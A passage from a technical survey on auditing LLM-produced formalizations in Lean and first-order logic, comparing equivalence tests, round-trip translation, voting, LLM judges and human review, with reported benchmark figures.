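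In E2, the candidate for the second premise is "nothing can fly" and the reference is A2, "no penguin can fly". The candidate is too strong because it implies the reference, but the reference doesn't imply it. If nothing can fly, then no penguin can, but in a world with a flying parrot, A2 can be true while the candidate is false. If the model had written "no penguin on the beach can fly", the candidate would be too weak, because the reference would imply it but it wouldn't imply the reference.

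The auditor can also compare whole sets of premises.

| Version | Do its premises prove A1 to A3? | Do A1 to A3 prove its premises? | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1: reversed rule | no | no | different claim |
| E2: lost condition | yes | no | too strong |
| E3: conclusion replaces rule | no | yes | too weak |
| E4: extra premise | yes | no | too strong |
| E5: two wrong signs | no | no | different claim |

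All five fail, though E5 fails only if the candidate and the reference both use F for "can fly". The query needs a separate comparison.

### Why any two theorems imply each other

In mathematics, this test accepts too many formalizations, because all theorems are equivalent when the prover can use Lean's whole library. For example, the prover can show that "5 is prime" implies "the square root of 2 is irrational" by ignoring the first statement and citing the library for the second.

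Better provers make the problem worse, because they can prove more statements outright. *SemantEq* (Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues, 2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol write proofs in both directions for 104 pairs of statements that human reviewers had judged non-equivalent. Two of the four prompts let the model use any proof that compiled, and with these it succeeded in both directions for 43 and 45 of the pairs. The test therefore has to limit the prover to methods that can show that one statement rewords the other but can't prove the theorem from scratch.

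BEq, which Qi Liu and colleagues introduced in 2025, limits the prover's tools. It assumes one statement and tries to derive the other. It first searches for a single fact that completes the proof, then uses a language model restricted to eleven of Lean's proof commands. It also checks that the proof mentions the assumed statement by name.

Poiroux, Weiss and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Autoformalization using Type Checking*, replaced the language model with a fixed series of attempts that runs on an ordinary processor. They call this version BEq+. For each direction, it makes up to three attempts:

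1. It looks for a one-step proof that uses the assumed statement.
2. It matches the conclusion of the assumed statement to the goal, then tries to show that the goal's hypotheses imply the assumed statement's hypotheses.
3. It derives the conclusion of the assumed statement separately and tries to prove the goal from it.

A few automatic commands for logic and algebra fill in the small steps. Poiroux and colleagues tested BEq+ on ProofNetVerif, their collection of 3,752 machine-written formalizations of undergraduate exercises, with each formalization labeled right or wrong by people. The one-step search recognized 30.9% of the correct formalizations, and the full series recognized 48.3%.

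Limiting the tools doesn't ensure that the proof depends on the assumed statement. An automatic command may prove the goal from the library alone, and a proof can mention a statement without needing it. Li and colleagues assembled 100 non-equivalent pairs to expose such failures, and BEq+ accepted 54 of them. These included all 18 pairs in which one statement had an extra claim that was easy to prove, and 13 of the 14 that paired a statement with an unrelated true fact. The set also included every error BEq+ had made on the ordinary test pairs, so 54% isn't its error rate in normal use.

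### What SemantEq allows

SemantEq limits the steps of the proof instead. Two statements are equivalent if a chain of permitted steps leads from each one to the other. There are four kinds of step:

- Rearrangement changes the logical form without adding or removing any basic claim.
- Rewriting uses an equation or an "if and only if" from the library. For example, "n is even" may become "n leaves remainder 0 when divided by 2".
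- A change of variables puts a particular value in place of a variable, or adds an unused variable.
- Weakening drops one of two claims joined by "and", adds a hypothesis, or makes a similar move of pure logic.

A chain can lead from a theorem to a special case of it, but normally not back, so the pair fails. SemantEq's search program looks for chains in both directions, then inspects the finished proof that Lean checks, not the commands that produced it. It also reruns the proof without the assumed statement and rejects the pair if the proof still succeeds.

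Li and colleagues acknowledge a gap in the definition. Some library equations hold only under certain conditions, and a prover can use other library theorems to show that those conditions are met. The proof can then depend on facts that the definition was supposed to exclude. Their programs restrict this use of theorems, so a pass is evidence of equivalence in meaning but doesn't prove it.

The table compares the two tests with human labels on 1,303 pairs from ProofNetVerif. Precision is the share of accepted candidates that people labeled as right, and recall is the share of right candidates that the test accepted. The last column, calculated from the paper's counts, is the share of all pairs on which the test and the label agree.

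| Labels | Test | Precision | Recall | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published | BEq+ | 96.6% | 48.8% | 80.9% |
| Published | SemantEq | 100% | 51.4% | 82.4% |
| Revised | BEq+ | 95.8% | 61.8% | 88.4% |
| Revised | SemantEq | 100% | 65.6% | 90.3% |

The revised labels favor SemantEq. Li and colleagues changed 102 labels from equivalent to non-equivalent, and they reviewed 88 of these because SemantEq's programs had failed to establish equivalence. A person made every final decision, but a review that starts from a test's rejections tends to find the labeling mistakes whose correction improves the test's results. The recall of 51.4% is the more cautious figure.

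The same problem affects the results for proofs by GPT-5.6 Sol. A second program, which audits these proofs, accepted none of the 104 non-equivalent pairs, but 102 of those are the relabeled pairs, so the relabeling largely guaranteed this result. The results for equivalent pairs are more informative. With the best prompt, the program accepted 330 of 407, compared with 266 for SemantEq's own search. A stronger prover can therefore find more of the right formalizations if a separate program checks its proofs.

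In practice, a pass is strong evidence that a formalization is right, but a failure is only weak evidence that it is wrong. Even with the revised labels, 127 of the 1,061 candidates that SemantEq rejected were right. Giving the search about nine times as much processor time recovered at most three more of the 407 equivalent pairs, so an auditor would do better to read the rejected candidates than to extend the search.

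### Theorems that depend on the candidate

A theorem in a large Lean project usually has others that build on it, and these can serve as tests. In *Benchmarking Testing in Automated Theorem Proving*, Kim, Han and Hwang (2026) removed a theorem from a project, had a language model write it again from an English description, and recompiled everything that depended on it. Suppose the description calls for a + b = b + a and the model writes a + b = a + b. The model's version compiles, but a later theorem that needs to swap a and b does not.

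The dataset contains 2,206 theorems from five projects, with an average of 41 dependent theorems each. GPT-5's versions compiled 85.7% of the time, and all the dependent theorems compiled 37.7% of the time. On a harder subset of 389 items, for which the model had to write both a proposition and its proof, its versions compiled 68.3% of the time and all the dependent theorems compiled 3.4% of the time.

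The 3.4% probably understates how often GPT-5 got the meaning right. A later proof may rely on the exact form of the theorem, so it can break if the model swaps the two sides of an equation or lists the hypotheses in another order. With two dependent theorems, Claude Sonnet 4 passed about 70% of the time, but with five or more it almost never did. Using more dependent theorems catches more errors of meaning, but it also makes a failure from a harmless difference in form more likely.

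Passing isn't conclusive either, because a formal statement with an unnecessary hypothesis passes if that hypothesis holds wherever later theorems use the statement. The method also can't test the newest theorems in a project, because nothing depends on them yet.

### Shadows and Brahmagupta's formula

*SHADOWBENCH* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) breaks the reference into smaller statements called shadows. The reference implies each shadow, and the shadows together imply the reference. For example, if a theorem says that A implies both B and C, its shadows might be "A implies B" and "A implies C". The candidate formalization has to imply every shadow, and a failure suggests that it is too weak. The shadows together also have to imply the candidate, and a failure there suggests that it is too strong.

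All of these statements are theorems, so equivalence alone would again be uninformative. The test is informative because most of the proofs connecting the statements are short and fixed in advance. A single Lean command is enough for 77.1% of them.

The benchmark has 178 problems at postgraduate to research level. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 4.8 and a toolkit for writing Lean proofs, produced code that compiled for 61.8% of the problems and passed all checks for 11.2%. Without the toolkit, the figures were 20.2% and 2.8%, so most of the additional code that compiled did not pass all checks. Of the best system's 110 compiled outputs, 20 passed in both directions, 20 looked too weak, 5 looked too strong, and 65 failed in both directions.

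One that failed both ways was supposed to be Brahmagupta's formula. For a quadrilateral whose corners lie on a circle, with sides a, b, c and d and half-perimeter s, the area is

√((s − a)(s − b)(s − c)(s − d))

In the reference, K is the area of the region with the four given corners. In the candidate, K is any non-negative number that satisfies K = ½ad sin α + ½bc sin γ, where α and γ are opposite angles that add up to 180°. A geometer would derive this equation by cutting the quadrilateral into two triangles. The model assumed it as a hypothesis and correctly proved the rest, but the result is an identity about K that doesn't establish that K is an area. Han and colleagues describe this as assuming the conclusion. More precisely, the model assumed one step of the proof, much as DeepSeek-R1 did with the Tokyo games in Case 177.

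A candidate's mistake can also be in a definition. In one problem, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to formalize a result about projective maps in algebraic geometry. Both defined "projective" as "proper", a weaker property, and then proved that every projective map is proper. The final statement has the right wording, so comparing only that line with the reference could miss the mistake.

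Two experts judged the compiled outputs of six systems. They accepted 43 of 242, as calculated from the paper's percentages. The shadow test accepted 40 of those 43 and none of the others, so it agreed with the experts 98.8% of the time. BEq+, which compares only the final statements, accepted 20 outputs, but the experts had rejected 12 of them. It still agreed with the experts 80.6% of the time, while a test that rejected everything would have agreed 82.2% of the time. When most candidates are wrong, precision and recall are more useful than agreement.

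The three correct candidates that the shadow test missed differed from the reference in how they named or declared their supporting definitions. Rewriting rules and a language model failed to match the two versions in these cases.

### Different predicates for the same sentence

Names cause even more trouble in first-order logic, where models often introduce their own predicates. *Do LLMs Really Struggle at NL-FOL Translation?* (Brunello, Geatti and colleagues, 2025) discusses the sentence "Every country located in EU is an EU country". The reference has separate predicates for being a country and being in the EU, while a model might use one predicate, "CountryInEU", for both. Neither formula relates "CountryInEU" to the other two predicates, so a solver can't prove the formulas equivalent.

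The MALLS dataset of sentences and formulas comes with a score that is meant to avoid this problem by pairing similar names and comparing truth tables. It gives the candidate 0.875 instead of 1, because it pairs "CountryInEU" with "InEU" and leaves "Country" without a partner. The score also ignores quantifiers, so a formula about some country can score 1 when the reference is about every country.

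Brunello and colleagues instead give the model a list of predicates with their meanings and use Z3 to test for equivalence. With this method, the reasoning model o3-mini matched the reference for 80% of the FOLIO premises they used. A fixed list makes the comparison exact and exposes E5, because F must mean "can fly" in both versions. But it also makes translation easier, because a model that has to use separate predicates for being German and being a politician can't merge them into "NaziGermanPolitician". The 80% figure may therefore overstate how well the model would do in a pipeline where it chooses its own predicates.

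If the model has already chosen its predicates, the auditor can add a definition that connects its vocabulary to the reference's, such as "something is a CountryInEU if and only if it is a country and is in the EU". With this definition, Z3 can prove the two formulas equivalent. The definition has to follow the model's own description of the predicate, because defining F as "cannot fly" would make E5 pass.

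### Information in another sentence

A reference formula may omit part of what a sentence states because another formula in the same story covers it. Brunello and colleagues give the example of "William Dickinson attended Westminster school for high school and then the University of Edinburgh". The reference omits that the University of Edinburgh is a university, but o3-mini's formula includes it, so the comparison counted o3-mini's formula as wrong. The same happened when o3-mini included a sentence's statement that *Westworld* is a television series and the reference included only its debut in 2016.

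Comparing whole sets of premises removes the mismatch if the missing fact appears elsewhere in the reference. However, it also accepts A1 to A3 with the conclusion ¬F(pip) added. The auditor should therefore compare both individual sentences and whole sets. If the sentences differ but the sets are equivalent, the auditor only has to check whether the extra information comes from the sentence or from the model's reasoning.

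### When the reference is wrong

If the reference is wrong, the comparison rejects correct translations and accepts those that repeat the mistake. Brunello and colleagues examined 302 FOLIO sentences that both o3-mini and GPT-4o-mini had failed on in every run, and found that the reference was wrong for 93 of them. For "Each building is tall", the reference meant that no building is tall. For "Some musicians love music", it used "if … then" instead of "and", which makes the formula true whenever something exists that isn't a musician.

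Some mistakes come from the instructions to annotators. The MALLS guidelines let annotators use either "for every" or "there is" if the sentence had no explicit cue such as "every" or "some". For example, the guidelines accepted a formula about a single turtle for "A turtle has a shell and can swim".

Reference formalizations in mathematics have similar error rates. Poiroux and colleagues checked two existing Lean 4 versions of ProofNet, a set of 371 undergraduate exercises, and found mistakes in 118 entries, or 31.8%. They corrected the mistakes in a new version called ProofNet#.

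The reviewers in *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* found wrong formulas in 42.5% of 275 FOLIO entries and 42% of 100 MALLS entries. They also judged 17.8% of the FOLIO entries and 51% of the MALLS entries to be ambiguous, so comparison with a single reference can mark a good reading as wrong. Correcting the datasets raised the measured accuracy of three models by 11 to 23 points.

| Model | FOLIO, original | FOLIO, corrected | MALLS, original | MALLS, corrected |
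|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 50.9% | 74.2% | 66.0% | 86.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48.4% | 61.5% | 49.0% | 68.0% |
| Qwen3-30B | 47.5% | 58.5% | 52.1% | 68.0% |

Gemma led GPT-4o-mini by only 2.5 points on the original FOLIO references and by 12.7 points on the corrected ones. The faulty references had hidden most of the difference between the models. Not all of the gain comes from better formulas, because the models also received corrected lists of predicates.

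Correcting the references doesn't remove all doubt about them. In 9.1% of FOLIO entries, the two reviewers disagreed before discussion about whether the original formula was correct. When a candidate fails the comparison, the auditor should therefore show both formulas to a reviewer without saying which is the reference.

The wrong references in FOLIO are often spurious formalizations themselves. When a solver ran the original formulas, its result differed from the recorded label only 18% of the time. If this percentage and the 42.5% refer to the same entries, at least 24% of them have a wrong formula but still produce the recorded label. Brunello and colleagues explain that FOLIO includes the formulas only so that a solver can check the labels, and a spurious formalization passes that check.

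## Back-translation, repeated translation and judges

A new problem has no reference formalization, so the auditor can only compare the formulas with the original text. A solver can't make this comparison because it works only on formulas. Researchers therefore either produce a second formula for the solver to compare with the first, or have a language model or a person compare the formula with the text.

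### Formalize, translate back, formalize again

A round trip translates a formula into English and then back into a second formula. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett use a language model to write a formula for a rule from a statute. A separate call to the model receives the formula without the rule and writes an English sentence, the back-translation. Another call receives only that sentence and writes a new formula. All three calls use the same fixed list of predicates. Z3 then tests whether the two formulas are equivalent.

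Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 each translated 150 rules from Texas traffic law and 77 from Texas wildlife law. Before any repair, the share of rules with equivalent formulas ranged from 44.7% (Claude on traffic) to 67.1% (GPT-5.2 on wildlife).

To test how well a pass indicates that a rule's meaning was preserved, Amrollahi and colleagues compared each rule with its back-translation, using a small model trained to recognize entailment between sentences. They counted the meaning as drifted if the model classified the two as contradictory or unrelated. Before repair, 15.1% of rules that passed had drifted, compared with 24.1% of those that failed. After repair, the figures were 16.2% and 28.7% across all repair methods combined.

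A pass therefore carries only a little information. Before repair, 195 of the 453 translations failed, including 47 of the 86 that had drifted. A random sample of 195 translations would contain about 37 of the 86 on average.

The drift measure is unreliable, so the blind check of 25 rules mentioned earlier is a useful supplement. The annotator found minor faults in 1 of the 14 formalizations that had passed the round trip and 3 of the 11 that had failed. Even if faults had no bearing on which formalizations passed, at least three of the four faulty ones would fall among the 11 failures about one time in five.

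The other eight failures were false alarms, because the first formalization was faithful and the meaning changed later. A recurring cause was that the back-translation restated an exception as a positive rule, which gave the new formula the opposite meaning. Rewording alone can also change a formalization. *Characterizing Paraphrase-Induced Failures in Lean 4 Autoformalization* (2026) tested competition problems that had been reworded without changing the mathematics. When the rewording made a problem more or less wordy, formalizations counted as consistent in only 50.0% of 1,368 cases. The true figure is probably higher, because the test used, BEq+, misses about half of all correct formalizations.

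When a round trip failed, a language model was prompted to identify the first faulty translation. GPT-5.2 picked the original formalization in 83% of traffic diagnoses and 97% of wildlife ones. Its instructions were to check the translations in order and stop at the first fault. With instructions to consider all three together, the original formalization's share of first-round diagnoses fell from 84% to 9% for traffic and from 96% to 16% for wildlife. A diagnosis that depends this much on the prompt is a poor basis for deciding which formula to change.

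Repair increased agreement much more than it reduced drift. According to the paper's counts, when each model diagnosed its own failures, the number of passing translations rose from 258 to 378, but the number that had drifted fell only from 86 to 80. The number that passed despite drifting rose from 39 to 57.

### Why E1 passes

An accurate back-translation of the reversed rule in E1 is "All birds are penguins", and an accurate formalization of that sentence is E1's formula again. Z3 reports that the two formulas are equivalent. The original sentence, "All penguins are birds", is not used after the first formalization.

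The same holds for any wrong formula. If the back-translation and the second formalization are both faithful, the last formula is equivalent to the first, even if the first doesn't match the original text, so E1 to E5 would all pass. Better language models make this worse, because if the later steps were perfect, the round trip would accept every formalization. Amrollahi and colleagues acknowledge this limit and give the example of a condition that is left out of the first formula and never restored in the later ones.

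Clark and Katz (2026), in *FOL-Proof*, measured how often round trips accept wrong formulas. They made a single change to correct formulas, such as reversing an implication or deleting a condition, and ran round trips with small open models. On ProofWriter, the round trip accepted 90.3% of the correct formulas and 78.0% of the altered ones, so passing multiplied the odds that a formula was correct by only 1.16. On PrOntoQA, another set of short generated sentences, it rejected just 16.0% of the altered formulas. On sentences with seven to ten predicates, however, it accepted only 0.9% of the correct formulas.

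Comparing the back-translation with the original text exposes E1 immediately, but only if the back-translation is literal. A language model may instead replace the odd literal sentence with the familiar one, as happened with Carl's barking dogs.

| Back-translation of E1's first premise | Old and new formulas | Back-translation and original text |
|---|---|---|
| "All birds are penguins" (literal) | equivalent | different |
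| "All penguins are birds" (corrected) | different | same |

An auditor should therefore make both comparisons. The solver's result is only indirect evidence about the first formalization, but it is fairly direct evidence that the back-translation describes the formula accurately. Once that is established, the auditor only has to compare two English sentences, the original and the back-translation. Clark and Katz tried a version of this, adapted from Monty, in which a language model checks whether the text and the back-translation cover each other's clauses. With Qwen2.5-7B, the check rejected 97.6% of the altered formulas on PrOntoQA and accepted 97.7% of the correct ones. On ProofWriter it accepted only 53.0% of the correct ones.

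### Agreement among several translations

Another way to get a second formula is to translate the text again from scratch. *Autoformalizing Mathematical Statements by Symbolic Equivalence and Semantic Consistency* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024) had GPT-4 formalize each problem ten times. Automated provers grouped the results that they could prove equivalent, and the system chose from the largest group. For a problem stating that 0.666… times 6 is 4, GPT-4 sometimes wrote the decimal correctly as 2/3 and sometimes as 0.66 or 0.6666. The correct versions can be proved equivalent, but the wrong ones differ from each other.

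This raised the share of correct choices from 37.5% to 42.0% on the MATH dataset and from 32.9% to 41.1% on miniF2F. Choosing a correct attempt whenever the ten included one would have added 19.5 to 26.5 points over a single attempt, so the method achieved less than half of the possible gain. Equivalence also failed to distinguish the correct version of the decimal problem from the trivial statement 4 = 4. Li and colleagues therefore added a score for how similar the back-translation was to the original text, which raised the shares to 45.3% on MATH and 43.6% on miniF2F.

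Voting works when mistakes are scattered. In an invented example, each of five translations is right 80% of the time and every sentence has only one possible misreading. If the mistakes are independent, the majority is right 94% of the time. Now suppose the model always misreads 10% of sentences and its other mistakes are spread evenly over the rest. Each translation is still right 80% of the time, but the majority is right only 89% of the time. More votes cannot raise this above 90%, because the vote is unanimously wrong on the sentences the model always misreads.

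Models can share real mistakes in this way. If several models read the "or" in Michelle's story as inclusive, as GPT-5 Nano did, they will all write the same contradictory premises. Using different models helps, but they have learned from much of the same text. *HyperLogic* (2026), a Chinese reasoning benchmark, combined independent translations by two models with several audits and expert review, but still warns that shared misinterpretations may remain.

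The most common reading of a rule can be unsafe. In *Safe Autoformalization*, Acar and Goldweber (2026) study security rules for Amazon's cloud. An enforced formula must be at least as strong as the rule it represents, or forbidden requests will get through. In 20 cases that experts adjudicated, choosing the largest group of equivalent formulas gave an unsafe result in five cases, and having a language model pick the most consistent candidate did so in two.

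In their alternative to counting votes, a solver sorts the candidates from strong to weak, and a language model then decides, one step at a time, whether moving to a weaker candidate is still safe. For the rule "All requests to the payment service must be authenticated", one candidate requires both sides to present certificates and a weaker one accepts any valid credentials. The model has to judge only the extra cases the weaker candidate allows, such as a request with an access key but no certificate. This method made no unsafe choice in the 20 cases, but the Wilson interval for the unsafe share extends to 16%, and a check of 152 further statements found at least three unsafe choices. When the same model judged each candidate as a whole, the result was unsafe in five of the 20 cases, and in six others the model rejected every candidate.

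### A translator that makes different mistakes

Clark and Katz get their second translation from a hand-built grammar of English instead of a language model. A parser finds the grammatical analyses of a sentence, another program works out the possible scopes of words like "every" and "not", and fixed rules turn each result into a formula. Z3 then checks whether the language model's formula is equivalent to any of them. One match is enough, because the sentence may be ambiguous. If the search is incomplete or the sentence contains an unsupported construction, the system abstains.

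On translations written by language models, the system's verdicts agreed with the reference labels at least 99.7% of the time on all four datasets. However, on ProofWriter it accepted only 77.8% of the correct formulas and abstained on the rest. A pipeline that answered only when the system had accepted the query and every premise made no mistakes, but it answered only 25.5% of ProofWriter questions. The datasets use controlled English, and each one needed its own settings, so the system might abstain much more often on prose like FOLIO's.

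The grammar also allows readings that people don't intend, such as taking "Some bird does not fly" to mean that no bird flies. The system accepted five formulas with this kind of mistake. A language model would be unlikely to make it, so the two kinds of translator complement each other.

### What judges miss

A language-model judge compares the formula with the text directly, so E1 is not guaranteed to pass, though the judge may still overlook the error. Kim and colleagues checked 50 verdicts of their judge, Claude Opus 4.5, by hand and found that it had missed six unfaithful formalizations. It had also raised false alarms, some over formulas that were equivalent rewordings. At most 50 of the formalizations were unfaithful, so the judge missed at least 12% of the unfaithful ones. Another signal had already flagged all 50 cases, so the check provides little evidence of how the judge performs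 on ordinary right answers.

One of the judge's misses was Case 41, where DeepSeek-R1 turned "a design by Max" into a design that Max adores. The misreading is explicit in the model's reasoning trace, but the judge received only the premises, the question and the Lean code. The formula had the right person and the right kind of object but the wrong relation between them. A literal back-translation, "a design that Max adores", would have made the mistake much easier to see.

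A judge's instructions also determine what it counts as an error. Kim and colleagues instructed the judge not to count axioms as errors merely because the proof didn't use them. A judge that applied this instruction loosely would excuse E1.

Adding judges doesn't necessarily help. Clark and Katz had three small models judge their altered formulas, and compared the best model, Qwen, with a majority vote of all three.

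| Dataset | Qwen: correct accepted | Qwen: altered rejected | Majority: correct accepted | Majority: altered rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 80.1% | 97.8% | 99.4% | 61.1% |
| PrOntoQA | 94.6% | 98.4% | 97.1% | 64.9% |
| LongFaithCheck (long sentences) | 98.8% | 49.9% | 99.9% | 26.8% |

The majority caught far fewer mistakes than Qwen did alone, because the other two judges accepted almost everything and outvoted it.

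A judge can agree with people on most statements and still miss most of the unfaithful ones. In Xu, Quan and Freitas (2026), *Reasoning without Gold Standards*, a judge based on GPT-5.4-mini agreed with human annotators on 90.5% of statements from ProofNet but missed 73.3% of the unfaithful ones. Its rates imply that only about 12% of the statements were unfaithful, so a judge that accepted everything would have agreed about 88% of the time. The same judge missed 9.8% of the unfaithful statements on miniF2F and 24.7% on everyday English inferences. Because the miss rate varies this much, an auditor has to measure it on the kind of problem being audited.

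The judge that Singh and colleagues trained needs only the problem and the formalization when it is used. But its training labels came from comparisons with references, so it may have learned to accept the references' omissions.

### Finding one fault and missing the next

The judges in these studies give one verdict on a whole statement. Feng, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization*, instead require a judge to show which phrase corresponds to which piece of Lean code. Their benchmark, FaithAlign, has 460 pairs of mathematical statements and formalizations, with 4,982 links between phrases and code that experts labeled faithful or unfaithful. If the formalization omits or invents a condition, the link for that condition has only one end. Applying the counterpart standard this way took four experts about eight person-months.

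GPT-6 Astra, the strongest of eight models, told faithful statements from unfaithful ones with a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on the two groups) of 93.1%. But it found every defect in only 34.3% of the defective statements, and in 4.5% of those with two or more. Its score for locating and labeling defects, which combines precision and recall and gives partial credit for partial overlap, was 47.8%. In statements with two defects, it found exactly one of them 68% of the time, compared with the 48% expected if it had found each defect independently at the same overall rate.

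Even with three attempts, the models on average failed to find nearly two-thirds of the defects. So a system that corrects only the defect a judge reports will often end up with a formalization that is still wrong.

Many of the missed defects depended on context. For example, a textbook by Axler defines F as either the real or the complex numbers, and a later exercise concerns a vector space over F. ProofNet's Lean version of the exercise covers only the complex numbers. A reader can't tell from the exercise alone that this is wrong, because the book defines F earlier. Even when given such passages, GPT-6 Astra failed to link 68.6% of the defects that involved context.

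Feng and colleagues also removed the context from 146 items, which left 85 with no definite answer. GPT-6 Astra recognized only 28.2% of these. For 52 of the 85, it judged correctly whichever reading the context supported, but without the context it gave a definite verdict every time. It evidently replaced the missing context with its own assumption, much as the models did with the contract clauses.

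### What a false alarm costs

If a system simply discards the formalizations that a judge rejects, a false alarm costs one answer. If it revises them, a false alarm can turn a correct formalization into a wrong one. Xu and colleagues work out how far this can go. Let w be the share of problems for which the system returns a wrong formalization that passes its existing checks, and c the share for which it returns a correct one. Add a check that misses a fraction m of those wrong formalizations and rejects a fraction f of those correct ones. If the sequence of attempts stays the same, the new share of wrong formalizations that pass, w′, satisfies

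mw ≤ w′ ≤ w + cf

For example, with w = 12%, c = 70%, m = 0.25 and f = 0.10, w′ lies between 3% and 19%. The lower end is what the system would get by discarding rejected formalizations. The upper end is what it would get if every formalization the new check rejects, wrong or correct, were replaced by a wrong one that passes. If the check has no false alarms, it can't raise w, whatever its miss rate.

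The bound doesn't account for how a judge's comments change the next attempt. In the experiments on everyday English inferences, 24% of the human-annotated problems began with a correct formalization that some check rejected. Revision fixed the formalization in 16% of the problems and made a correct one wrong in 8%. In one case, a revision meant to complete the reasoning added the plausible premise that someone was human, which wasn't in the text, and the judge didn't flag it.

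Judges can still be useful. Removing the judge that compares individual statements with the text raised the measured share of wrong formalizations that passed by 6.2 points to 15.2% on ProofNet, and by 17.3 points to 28.0% on the everyday inferences. But another language model measured these shares, and it missed 72.1% of unfaithful outputs on ProofNet. A system should keep the version before each revision so that a person can restore it if the judge was wrong.

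### Where people are needed

When the text allows several readings and the choice affects the verdict, the decision has to be made by a person who knows what the text was meant to achieve. That person may not be a logician, but Acar and Goldweber's method can supply the question to ask them. Suppose the weakest candidate formalization known to be strong enough for the payment rule requires certificates and a signed token, and the strongest one that the rule certainly implies requires only valid credentials of any kind. The solver can describe the situations in between, where every request has valid credentials but some lack a certificate or a token. The owner of the service then only has to say whether those situations comply with the rule.

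People should also read the formalization whenever a serious decision depends on the proof, because a misreading shared by the models can pass every automatic check. When the stakes are lower, the auditor can send them only the cases where translations disagree, where a judge objects, or where the text refers to definitions elsewhere. They also need a random sample of the cases that passed, because otherwise they will never see a wrong formalization that all the models agree on.

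Reviewers do better with a readable description than with formulas, if the description is accurate. Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, studied people reviewing changes to policies that control access to cloud systems. Their tool computes an exact description of the requests a policy allows, has a language model simplify it, and rejects the simplified version if it differs too much from the exact one. With the tool, reviewers' accuracy on the hardest task rose from 39% to 93%. For logic problems, a back-translation that has passed the solver's equivalence test could help reviewers in the same way. The students Guo and colleagues studied recognized 83% of unfaithful steps from such rewordings.

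The reviewer should see each sentence beside its back-translation, without the verdict or the gold label, and mark which phrases correspond before judging the whole. Disagreement between reviewers is also worth recording. In *Beyond Compilation* (2026), three reviewers considered a Lean statement about a map between groups. The text stated that the map preserves the group structure, while the Lean version relied on the map's type to guarantee this. Two reviewers rejected the formalization and one accepted it. They agreed on the mathematics but disagreed about whether a property has to appear in the statement itself. The auditor has to settle that question before the review begins.

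## What to do with a right answer from a wrong formalization

When a check flags a formalization, the system's operator has to decide whether to show the user the answer without having the gold label. Suppose 80% of flagged formalizations are unfaithful, 40% of those still give the right answer, and the faithful ones flagged by mistake all give the right answer. Then 52% of the flagged answers are right, so an operator who withholds them all withholds slightly more right answers than wrong ones.

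### Withhold, repair or fall back

The operator can sometimes keep the answer by repairing the formula and running the solver again. If someone restores the lost condition in E2, the solver still returns False, but the proof now depends on Pip being a penguin, so the operator can serve the answer with the new proof. The repair has to start from the text, because a model that rewrites formulas until the old verdict returns can write E3. Automatic repair is also unreliable. After failed round trips, it raised agreement much more than it reduced drift.

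CPUNeSy, Li and colleagues' system, withholds answers instead. The language model proposes facts and if-then rules, and a gate admits a proposal only if a checker finds support for it in the source text. The gate also rejects any fact whose predicate appears as the conclusion of a rule. This is the restriction that blocks E3.

Li and colleagues tested the restriction on 120 legal questions by adding the target conclusion to the premises. The gate rejected all 120 additions, which its design guarantees. In the original runs, only the prompt stated the restriction, but the models followed it. With a wider vocabulary, two translations of the same question agreed on a wrong answer for 9 of 240 questions. With the restricted vocabulary, the system gave 233 answers, all of them right. Even so, 72 of the 1,804 facts the model wrote didn't exactly match the facts behind the stories. Some may be harmless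 rewordings, and nobody has checked whether the others led to spurious formalizations.

Li and colleagues measured the effect of the source check on ContractNLI, the dataset of non-disclosure agreements. The first version of the system translated each question twice and gave an answer only if both translations led to it. In the second version, a language model also compared every fact that contributed to the answer with the contract, and the system withheld the answer if any fact lacked support. Both versions used the same translations, so only the source check can explain the difference in their results. In a third version, the model answered the withheld questions itself.

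| Model and policy | Right | Wrong | Withheld | Coverage | Wrong among served |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, agreement only | 1,533 | 252 | 306 | 85.4% | 14.1% |
| DeepSeek, with source check | 1,482 | 189 | 420 | 79.9% | 11.3% |
| DeepSeek, with source check and fallback | 1,742 | 349 | 0 | 100% | 16.7% |
| Seed 2.0 Lite, agreement only | 858 | 128 | 51 | 95.1% | 13.0% |
| Seed 2.0 Lite, with source check | 844 | 120 | 73 | 93.0% | 12.4% |
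| Seed 2.0 Lite, with source check and fallback | 880 | 157 | 0 | 100% | 15.1% |

With DeepSeek, the source check withheld 63 wrong answers, a quarter of the total, and 51 right ones. If a right answer earns one point, a withheld answer earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses c points, the check raises the total score when c is above 0.81 (51/63). With Seed, it withheld 8 wrong answers and 14 right ones, so c has to be above 1.75 (14/8).

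This calculation treats all 51 right answers as losses. Some of them may have rested on facts that the contract doesn't support, and in those cases the check was correct to flag them. Others were presumably false alarms. Li and colleagues have no independent labels for the facts, so they can't tell which are which.

CPUNeSy attaches a certificate to each entailment or contradiction it returns, but not to Neutral answers. With DeepSeek, 12.0% of the certified answers were wrong, compared with 10.3% of the Neutral ones. The certificate guarantees only that the answer follows from the admitted premises. Those premises can still be wrong, because the source checker is itself a language model and can misread the source in the same way as the translator.

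The fallback's accuracy depends on the task. DeepSeek answered 62% of the withheld contract questions correctly, and 81% of the withheld questions on a test of medical calculations. On yes-or-no questions about which theorems in Lean's library follow from which, it got 9 of 21 right, no better than chance. An operator should therefore measure the fallback on the withheld cases alone, and tell the user when no proof supports an answer.

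### Reviewing the rules once

A company that answers thousands of questions about the same policy can have people review the policy's formal rules once and then reuse them. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, describes an Amazon service that works this way to check a chatbot's answers against a policy document, such as an airline's refund rules.

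A language model first translates the policy into rules and describes each variable in English. The service then helps an expert review them by warning about contradictory rules and unused variables, showing the rules in fixed English templates, and generating test cases. For each chatbot answer, three language models separately translate the text into premises and a conclusion. By default, the service continues only if all three translations support the same inference. A solver then tests whether the premises contradict the rules, so that a vacuous proof never leads to approval, before testing whether the conclusion follows from the premises and the rules.

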